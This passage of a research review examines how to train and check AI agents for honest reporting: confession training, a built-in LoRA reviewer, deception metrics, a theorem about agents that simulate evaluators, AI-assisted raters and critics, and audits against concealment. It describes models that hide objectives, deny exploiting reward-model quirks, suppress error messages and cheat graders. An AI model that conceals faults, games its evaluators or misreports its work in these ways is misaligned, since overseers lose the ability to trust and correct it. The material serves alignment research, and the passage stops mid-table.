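Two further experiments help explain when such training works. In the first, the model trained only on admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation. It then revealed no details of its hidden objectives in any task. The model apparently has to learn from mistakes it makes itself. Confession training meets this condition, because the model reports on its own answers.

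The second experiment tested whether the effect of the labels depended on the facts or on what the model believed. The researchers chose hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training data had the model correctly call that answer false, contradicting what it apparently believed, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. When the data had it call the wrong answer true, much of the improvement came back. So an evaluator's correct labels can still undermine honesty training if they require the model to assert things it doesn't believe.

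Li and colleagues also tried leaving the working model unchanged and questioning a trained copy that had the working model's transcripts. The copy detected hidden objectives slightly less well, revealed fewer details, and was vulnerable to cover stories in all four tasks. But it still did far better than the working model, which had none of the training's side effects.

### A reviewer inside the model

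Dietz and colleagues built the reviewer into the model as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model works, so training the reviewer can't affect the model's behaviour. After the model has answered, the developers switch the adapter on and ask for a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".

They designed the training data to avoid producing an evaluation simulator. If the example reviews contained only what an outsider could infer from the answer, the model would most easily learn to imitate that outsider. So a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote two system prompts for each task, a neutral one and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. It saw the answers to both prompts before writing its reviews, so it had information an outside reviewer would lack. The final data contained 28,321 examples on 11 topics.

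The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's made-up preferences and to deny doing so. One such preference was for mentioning countries' populations in parentheses. Half of the answers under review exploited such preferences.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
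| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter, best version | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The model with the adapter, reading its original internal states | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The first row makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the model had learned to deny everything. An ordinary copy of Llama, not trained on the made-up preferences, flagged almost half of the faulty answers, which means many of those answers contained visible clues. The improvement from 72.2% to 96.0% is still large, although the ordinary copy had not been trained to write reviews.

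The last row matters because Dietz and colleagues attribute the method's success to the reviewer's access to the model's internal states. In the best-performing version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the conversation, which changes those states slightly. The reviewer did worse when it worked from the exact states that had produced the answer. The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge, because some of them named the made-up preferences, which didn't appear in any training example.

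Another experiment estimated how much the reviewer relied on self-knowledge. The researchers swapped the neutral and biased system prompts, so that the prompt no longer matched the answer. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model reviewing its own answers, and by 4.5 points for a Gemma model that had learned from and reviewed the answers of a different model, Qwen. The second reviewer had no access to the intentions behind the answers, so it must have used visible clues. The researchers attribute the remaining 4.7 points to self-knowledge but call the calculation approximate. By this estimate, the trained reviewer relied partly on self-knowledge and partly on clues that an outsider could also use.

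The reviewer was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it had trained on that specific fault. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, honesty training cannot help, because the model has no hidden knowledge to reveal.

False alarms would matter in ordinary use, where faults are rarer than in this test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are faulty. At the best version's rates, the reviewer would flag about 10 faulty answers and 47 clean ones, so roughly five of every six flags would be wrong. Lowering the reward for all flagged answers would therefore mostly penalize clean ones.

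### Admissions that are false or incomplete

Some models also make false admissions without any training in disclosure. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in response to 7 or 8 of 40 questions about each. Two Qwen models did so at most once in 40 questions. A judge that rewards every admission would encourage false ones, so honesty training has to penalise false admissions as well as false denials.

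Models are also poor at describing their general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations in the abstract and asked models how they would behave. The answers understated harmful conduct and had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Asking models to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, which suggests that the little the models got right was not specific to themselves.

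A confession is easier because the model has access to the record of a particular run. The findings are still a reason to ask an agent whether it deleted a file in this run rather than whether it tends to delete files.

### Rewarding what the listener ends up believing

An agent can mislead a rater without making any false statement. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures belief misalignment, the gap between what a listener believes after each message and what is true.

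In one of their four kinds of dialogue, a language model plays a seller who knows the features of a house, and another plays a buyer who doesn't. The formal model assumes that the buyer trusts the seller and takes each statement to be true with probability 1 − ε, for a small ε. Suppose the house is small and has no garage, the buyer initially gives each fact a probability of 0.5, and ε is 0.05. If we measure misalignment by adding up the errors in the buyer's probabilities, it starts at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It rises to 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 if the seller claims that the house is large, and falls to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 if the seller admits that it is small.

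If the seller avoids the subject, misalignment stays at 1, lower than after the lie but higher than after the admission. Rewarding low misalignment therefore discourages silence as well as lying, whereas penalizing only false statements would not discourage silence.

According to Abdulhai and colleagues, this measure matched people's judgments of deception better than the existing measures they tested. Across eight models, about 26% of dialogue turns were deceptive even when the prompts seemed harmless. Models trained with RLHF averaged 43%. Training with a reward that discouraged deception over whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models, but this is not a comparison of one model before and after training.

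The reward is close to what raters of agents need, because it directly targets their mistaken beliefs. But the researchers could calculate it only because they had written the facts about the house themselves. To use it for an agent's real work, developers would first have to uncover the hidden state, at least in the training tasks. They would then have to hope that the agent stayed honest about facts they hadn't uncovered. The listener in the formal model is also more trusting than many raters, so an agent that learned to correct that listener's beliefs might still leave a suspicious rater with false beliefs.

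### What the impossibility theorem establishes

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about how reliable such training is. Under Theorem 5.1, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

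Suppose an agent is asked 1,000 training questions and has the correct answer to each. It gets 1 point whenever the answer it gives matches the evaluator's verdict.

| Evaluator's verdicts | Honest agent's points | Simulator's points |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong, at random | about 980 | about 980 |
| 20 wrong, whenever the log is silent | 980 | 1,000 |

Random mistakes don't favour the simulator, because the truth is still the best prediction of each verdict. In the last row, the agent can predict the mistakes from the log, so matching them earns 20 extra points. In the proof, similarly, a robustly capable agent always chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, so it chooses the verdict where truth and verdict differ. It also has an accurate model of its environment, so it doesn't believe that answer.

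The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes robust capability, meaning that the agent finds the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. The agent makes one decision for one reward, and the best policy must depend on the state of the environment. The agent and the developers must share the same concepts, so that every question has a clear meaning. The agent's answer must not influence anything else that determines its reward, so the evaluator must reach a verdict without learning anything from the answer.

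Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The honest agent and the simulator earn the same reward in training, as in the first row of the table. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform equally well may produce either. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such strategy can guarantee an honest agent, but they don't estimate how likely a dishonest one is.

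### Whether confession training escapes it

Confession training breaks one assumption of Theorem 5.1, because the judge reads the confession before reaching a verdict, and the confession can contain evidence that changes its judgment. This probably explains the word-count experiment. The judge made predictable mistakes about the texts, which the model learned to exploit. But when a confession identified a particular sentence with the wrong number of words, even a weak judge could confirm the error, so the predictable mistakes did not carry over to judging confessions.

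This escape works only for faults that the judge can check. A model trained to maximise the confession reward learns to write whatever report the judge is most likely to accept. Suppose an agent has introduced a subtle security flaw. If it reports only some minor faults, the judge notices the omission 1% of the time. If it also describes the flaw, the judge fails to understand the explanation and marks the report inaccurate 5% of the time. The agent therefore gets a higher average reward by leaving out the flaw. The theorem's formal conditions still don't apply, but its reasoning does, because the judge's mistakes are predictable and the agent benefits from fitting its reports to them.

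The theorem requires only one learnable mistake of this kind, but in practice the number matters. In the last row of the table, perfect simulation earns only 2% more than honesty, and an agent in real training might never discover that advantage. Reporting what happened may also be easier to learn than predicting a judge's errors. But the advantage grows as tasks become harder to check, and a more capable agent is better able to discover it. Confession training is therefore most convincing for blatant, verifiable misconduct, such as a rigged test or a file the agent never opened, and least convincing for work that the judge doesn't understand.

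Theorem 5.2 applies to all the methods above, because each eventually has to work where no evaluator has checked the facts. Experiments are needed to find out whether they fail there, since that depends on what the model tends to learn when honesty and simulation earn the same reward. In one encouraging result, GPT-4.1 trained on quiz mistakes admitted hidden objectives that AI monitors reading its transcripts almost never detected, so it wasn't just predicting what an outside reader would conclude. The results of Dietz and colleagues are more mixed, because their reviewer relied about as much on visible clues as on self-knowledge.

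The impossibility result covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Feedback based on the agent's internal states might avoid it, and Friedl and colleagues suggest studying this. Developers can also strengthen the judge so that it can confirm more kinds of fault, or expose a model's denials of them, which makes it better for the model to admit those faults.

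## What kind of help makes raters more accurate?

Human raters can also work with an AI assistant that looks up evidence, explains what the evidence means, gives its own verdict, or lists the faults it has found. Any of these can help when the assistant is right, but some also lead to over-reliance, where raters accept the assistant's judgment even when it is wrong.

When raters rely too much on an assistant, they copy its mistakes, and those mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn to exploit. This can harm training more than you would expect from the raters' average accuracy.

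### Dividing the work between people and an AI

In the most detailed comparison, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. Gemini had written the 1,918 sentences in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the truth.

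The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

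The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowdworkers without help averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence. But the AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority vote. The researchers therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the rest. This produced about 30 more correct judgments and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

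The researchers chose the 62% limit using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences. But a range of limits below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on that exact limit.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. There were ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. In the table, "no clear change" means no statistically significant difference from having no help.

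| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
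| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but the accuracies for right and wrong verdicts fit the 67.3% in its statistical appendix.)

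Only the selected quotations, shown with the search results, significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who got this help did not see the AI's verdict. The quotations made them more accurate when the verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but the published figures imply that when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 45%, from 61.5% without help.

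A calculation shows how a verdict can do this. Suppose raters copy the verdict half of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Their accuracy would rise from 71.3% to about 86% when the verdict is right, which matches the experiment, and fall to about 31% when it is wrong. Their actual accuracy when the verdict was wrong was 45%, so they were not just copying, and the rest of the output probably helped some of them notice the error. Copying was still a bad strategy on these sentences, because the verdicts were right 60.5% of the time and unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time.

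Raters who are shown quotations draw their own conclusions. The assistant also collects quotations before it reasons about them, and that step may have gone well even if the reasoning did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence behind a wrong verdict was often still useful and perhaps correct. When the AI was unsure about a sentence, its conclusion was the part most likely to be wrong, so leaving it out removed much of the risk of misleading raters.

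Confidence scores are meant to help raters spot doubtful verdicts, but a rater who sees "accurate, low confidence (60%)" learns that the verdict is more likely right than wrong. Raters would know to ignore it only if they knew that their own accuracy on such sentences was higher than 60%, and nobody told them that. However, the evidence that confidence scores make things worse is thin. The effect of verdicts with confidence was barely significant (p = 0.042), and at least one display without a significant effect narrowly missed the usual threshold.

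Showing raters opposing arguments avoided over-reliance on the assistant but did not help them, even when the assistant's main verdict was right. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers think many raters may have ignored the text. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, and a strict correction for nine comparisons with the unaided group would require a value below 0.006. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the verdict. All forms of help made raters slower, and the search results alone took the most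 time.

### When raters get better

To get enough votes on each sentence, the researchers repeated the test with quotations and invited everyone from the earlier experiments. The majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, the study's best result. The paper compares this with 89.3% from raters who were mostly new to the task, and acknowledges that practice could explain part of the difference.

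A final round of experiments, with the same pool of raters, makes a fairer comparison possible.

| Who decided the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Later round, quotations | 91.3% |
| Final round, no help | 90.3% |
| Final round, quotations | 90.5% |
| Final round, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

By the final round, unaided raters averaged 82.7% accuracy on the whole set, up from 75.1%. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice with this and similar tasks, although the people who kept taking part may already have been better raters. By then, quotations added almost nothing to accuracy. Showing raters the full output with confidence lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

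Verdicts became more harmful because more accurate raters lose more by copying them. A rater who is right 67.3% of the time loses 6.8 points of accuracy on average by copying a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time, while a rater who is right 74.1% of the time loses 13.6 points. Quotations may have lost their value because practised raters could find good evidence themselves.

Dividing the work by confidence still helped after raters had gained practice, but the assistant's help no longer made them more accurate. Developers who employ the same raters for months would therefore have to keep testing whether an assistant still helps them, and repeat the test whenever they changed the assistant. A model much stronger than the one from 2024 would leave people fewer sentences to decide, and they might no longer be more accurate than the model on those.

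### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

An earlier experiment had already shown over-reliance on explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers claims written by others to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw, for each claim, either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with its verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued for and against the claim.

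Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Explanations also seemed more efficient, since people took about 1 minute per claim with them and 2.5 minutes with passages. The results changed when the researchers separated the 78% of claims that ChatGPT judged correctly from the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
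|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not read the doubtful ones more closely. Many said they had found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted from the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic.

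These figures also help to reconcile the experiment with the one at DeepMind. If p is the share of claims on which the explanation is right, explanations beat passages when

87p + 35(1 − p) > 79p + 54(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 70%. ChatGPT's 78% was a little above that, so the two kinds of help came out almost equal. The assistant at DeepMind was right only 60.5% of the time on the sentences that people judged, and there evidence did better. The calculation assumes that people trust explanations equally whatever their quality, and the two studies used different claims, so the limit of 70% is only a rough guide. It does suggest that explanations are least suitable for the cases that developers most want people to look at.

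People who resisted a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's place of death and burial false, then gave details that supported the claim. About 41% of the correct judgments made despite a wrong explanation relied on such contradictions. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would remove one of the few clues people had.

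A newer experiment found less harm from explanations when people could easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims each. Everyone saw an AI's verdict with a percentage for its certainty, and could open two documents the AI had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. People then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

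People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of the certainty, and 35.5% when given neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Between 55% and 57% of people with an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one.

This only partly replicates the earlier findings. Every group saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. People also still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The explanations pointed to particular parts of the documents, which made them closer to evidence than a free-form summary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which discusses the same finding, warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

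In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective tasks, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model then scored much higher against labels made with suggestions than against labels made without them, so a developer who relied on the assisted labels would mistake agreement for accuracy.

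### Quotations, citations and links

Evidence helps raters only if it supports the claim it is cited for. At DeepMind, a program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, which ruled out invented quotations. It couldn't rule out quotations that were irrelevant, came from a poor source or left out important context that came next, and raters saw a warning about this.

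None of these experiments measured how often a citation supports the claim beside it, but Si and colleagues did measure whether the evidence was complete. Their ten passages contained everything needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases, and at least one necessary sentence in 93.0%. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it was not. People who saw the passages were also less accurate when evidence was missing. In the group that saw both passages and explanations, the explanations cited the passages by number, but people still followed many of the wrong explanations.

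The design of the display can affect how often people check sources. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where a click opened the document on the same screen, 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim. Raters who follow 28% of an agent's links at random would miss about 72% of the citations that don't support their claims, and training would reward those citations as if they were good.

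Even people who open the evidence can judge it by its appearance. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants took numbers as a sign that a document was reliable. The models trained by Wen and colleagues learned to use invented statistics to persuade raters who were short of time.

### Critics that look for faults

A critique points the rater to possible errors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw model-written critiques. Two years later, the company tested such critiques on code from ChatGPT's training data.

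*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on quoted parts of a program. To get programs with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. The inserted bugs made the rankings more reliable because contractors knew at least one bug that a good critique had to mention.

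For comparison, contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

But CriticGPT also complained about trivial matters and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, though no more than CriticGPT did. They also made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its critiques.

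If raters believe a critic's false report of a bug, they give a correct program a lower rating, which is an underestimation error in training. The agent then has an incentive to write code that the critic won't flag, whether or not that code is better. A critic that reports more problems finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and giving extra credit for each additional comment, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

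The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without this search through many critiques, on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of the data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Nobody established which ratings were right, so contractors trusting the critic too much could also explain some of the difference.

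A critique is safer than a verdict if the rater understands it well enough to check it. A programmer can test the claim that "this line lets users open files outside the permitted directory", but if told only that "this program is wrong", they have to find the reason themselves. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on ratings made with critiques, and they warn that a critic could remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own. *FindTheFlaws*, a later paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides solutions with annotated errors for testing critics and other forms of oversight. Researchers can use the annotations to count false alarms as well as missed errors.

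### Training for solutions that people can check

Developers can train the model to produce work that is easier to check, instead of helping raters with difficult work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with primary school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately than those from before training, and OpenAI says they made nearly twice as many errors.

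The alternative uses a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a person. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the larger model to convince the verifier, with correct solutions when instructed to be helpful and with wrong ones when instructed to be sneaky. They trained a new verifier on examples of both and repeated the process.

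The reward depended on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem and role. If V was above zero, the helpful role received V for a correct answer and −V for a wrong one, and the sneaky role received the opposite. Any solution with an average or lower score received −1. A helpful solution had to be correct and convincing to receive a positive reward, while the sneaky solutions kept exposing what the verifier overlooked.

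Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became correct more often, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to check as solutions from before training, and more of them were correct. The model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

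The method needs a set of problems with known answers. When the researchers rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not change significantly from round to round, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the main model, measured by training compute. A verifier of equal size led to good performance, but the solutions were hard to check.

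*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, called a translator, learns to rewrite those solutions so that a weaker model can check them. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division.

This suits mathematics because a proof can be checked without knowing how anyone found it. Readers of an agent's report, however, want to know what happened during the run. A translator could turn a confusing record into a clear and consistent story that leaves out the failed installation. Checking the story's logic would not reveal the omission, so the checker would also need the record.

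### From one sentence to a long run

Judging a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C is a much smaller task than judging an agent that has worked for hours. The evidence about strawberries is public and the agent had no hand in it, while the evidence about a run comes from logs and files that the agent may have changed. A fact-checker also starts with a specific claim, whereas someone rating a run has to notice what the report leaves out. If an agent skipped 85 files, for example, no quotation from the log can show that directly.

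The amount of work also grows quickly. DeepMind's raters got through about 14 sentences an hour, so a report with 30 claims would take one rater more than two hours, and the best results came from several raters voting on every sentence. CriticGPT's tests used short pieces of code that did not span multiple files or require searching through a project. McAleese and colleagues say that these tests do not represent the agents they expected in the future, and that they had not studied bugs spread over many lines.

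The finding about verdicts probably carries over best, because it concerns how people treat a ready-made answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface with green check marks that repeated an agent's own claims. It made people more confident but did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. A display that shows the relevant file or web page without a mark of approval is closer to DeepMind's quotations. Its benefit is less certain, because the benefit was small for quoted sentences, faded with practice, and depends on a model choosing the right few pages from a long record.

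Dividing the work by confidence could save a lot of time with agents, but raters never see the AI's confident mistakes. Going by the published figures, DeepMind's combined method still got about 167 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 125 of these errors, or three quarters, were in sentences that the AI was confident about and that no rater judged under this method, so better help for raters cannot correct them. Training could make this problem worse, because an agent would earn high rewards for any kind of bad work that the AI confidently approved, and no person would review that work.

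## Can audits make concealment unprofitable?

Helping raters has no effect on runs that no rater examines. Developers can audit some of those runs by inspecting the full trajectory, and lower the agent's reward if it hid something. Audits are therefore harsher than confessions, which let an agent keep the reward it got by cheating.

### The deterrence condition

Concealment stops paying on average when

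share of runs audited × detection rate × penalty > gain from concealment.

The detection rate is the share of concealments in audited runs that the audit finds. In the CUDA example, where installation succeeds half the time, suppressing error messages raised the agent's observed return from 3.5 to 4.5, a gain of 1. Suppose the detection rate is 91% and developers subtract the penalty from the rating.

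| Share of runs audited | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| All | above about 1.1 |
| One in four | above about 4.4 |
| One in ten | above about 11 |
| One in a hundred | above about 110 |

This arithmetic is illustrative, not a measurement. It assumes that the audit penalises the instruction that suppresses errors, which appears in the record of every run. If the audit penalised only failures that the agent had hidden, half of the runs would contain nothing to find, and the penalties would have to double. If a caught agent also lost the gain, each penalty could be 1 lower.

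Rare audits also produce few examples of caught concealment to train on. If developers audit one run in ten, an agent that conceals something in 10 of 1,000 runs will be caught about once, and the other nine or so concealments will earn extra reward.

Some developers remove the gain from cheating without adding a penalty. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes training in which confirmed cheating gets a reward of zero, the same as a failure.

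Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing or getting caught. The expected reward is then 1 minus the chance of getting caught for cheating, and the chance of success for an honest attempt. If developers audit every run and catch 91% of cheating, cheating has the higher expected reward only on tasks where honest attempts succeed less than 9% of the time. If they audit one run in ten, that threshold rises to about 91%.

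### When audits accuse honest agents

Audits sometimes find concealment where there was none. If they accuse a share f of the honest runs they inspect, honest agents pay penalties too, and only the difference deters concealment:

share audited × (detection rate − f) × penalty > gain.

With f at 5% and one run in ten audited, the penalty has to rise from about 11 to 11.6 points. One honest run in 200 then loses 11.6 points, an average loss of 0.06 points per honest run. This average stays the same if developers audit every run, because the penalty can then be a tenth as large. The average loss depends much more on the quality of the audits. If f were 30%, it would be 0.49 points.

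A loss of that size can change what an agent attempts. When CUDA installs successfully 35% of the time, an open attempt is worth 0.25 on average. If raters correctly value stopping at 0 and audits never accuse an agent that stopped, an average loss of 0.49 makes stopping look better than trying.

### Errors that an agent can learn

The detection rate is fixed in the formula, but training can lower it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose automatic grader it could fool. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor read the model's internal activity, and another was a much larger language model that read the answers. In most runs, the model was still cheating at the end.

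The researchers then simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and sometimes flipping it at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. An agent can't learn to exploit a monitor's random errors, just as it can't learn to exploit an evaluator's random mistakes. But real monitors make the same mistakes repeatedly, and the model learned to produce answers that they misjudged.

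For the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, Wong and colleagues calculated that cheating was worth 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The second figure assumes about 35% of attempts succeed and allows for correct answers that the monitor wrongly flagged. Training favored honest attempts, consistent with that comparison. With real monitors, the detection rate at the end of training is what matters, and accuracy measured before training predicted it poorly.

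Raising the penalty is a risky way to compensate. Monitors that intervened often or imposed heavy penalties suppressed cheating more, but the model also learned to evade them more often. Adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating with and without a monitor. This fits the deterrence condition, since an agent that can solve a problem honestly gains less by cheating.

### Many cheap ratings and a few full inspections

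Full inspections cost far more than quick ratings, so developers have to decide how many of each to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using questions with two possible answers. A small language model supplied cheap labels, some of them wrong, at a hypothetical price of $0.10 each. The correct answers served as expensive labels, priced at $1 each. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the expensive ones.

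| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

On a small budget, the model learned more from many cheap, rough labels than from a few expensive, correct ones. Once it had learned most of what it could from the rough labels, further money was better spent on correct ones. If exactly 90% of the labels are cheap, $257 buys about 135 expensive labels and 1,220 cheap ones. Using the expensive labels on the questions where the model was least certain gave 79% accuracy at that budget, a gain within the margin of error. Larger models needed fewer expensive labels.

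The same mixture could work less well for agents that hide things, because an agent can learn to act in ways that produce wrong ratings. The classifier in this experiment had no influence over which labels were wrong. Ratings made without a full inspection would then reward concealment in every batch, and the few full inspections would have to undo the effect. Mallen and Belrose expect reinforcement learning to bring further difficulties.

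*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that more cheap ratings can't fully replace inspections. An automatic checker could accept exactly the same answers in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and another where some are wrong. Training would leave the same record in both, so no analysis of that record could show which world the developers are in. They would need information from outside the checker, such as an audit that establishes whether an accepted answer is correct.

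Researchers tested audits on a toy task in which a very small model had to replace a series of digits and the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and trained against the errors they found, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. Partial audits can be enough when the errors they find resemble the ones they miss. That is likely here because copying a planted hint produced a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

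### Which runs to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested partial audits on programming problems similar to those Wong and colleagues used. The model attempts each problem 16 times. The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward is above the average for the group of 16, divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

An attempt that passed the quick check got a reward of 3.5, and one that failed it got 0.5. In most experiments, a cheat, meaning an attempt that passed the quick check but failed the full tests, got −2.5 if an audit caught it. Training lasted 40 steps and started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its attempts.

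| Share of passing attempts audited | Which ones | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53% |
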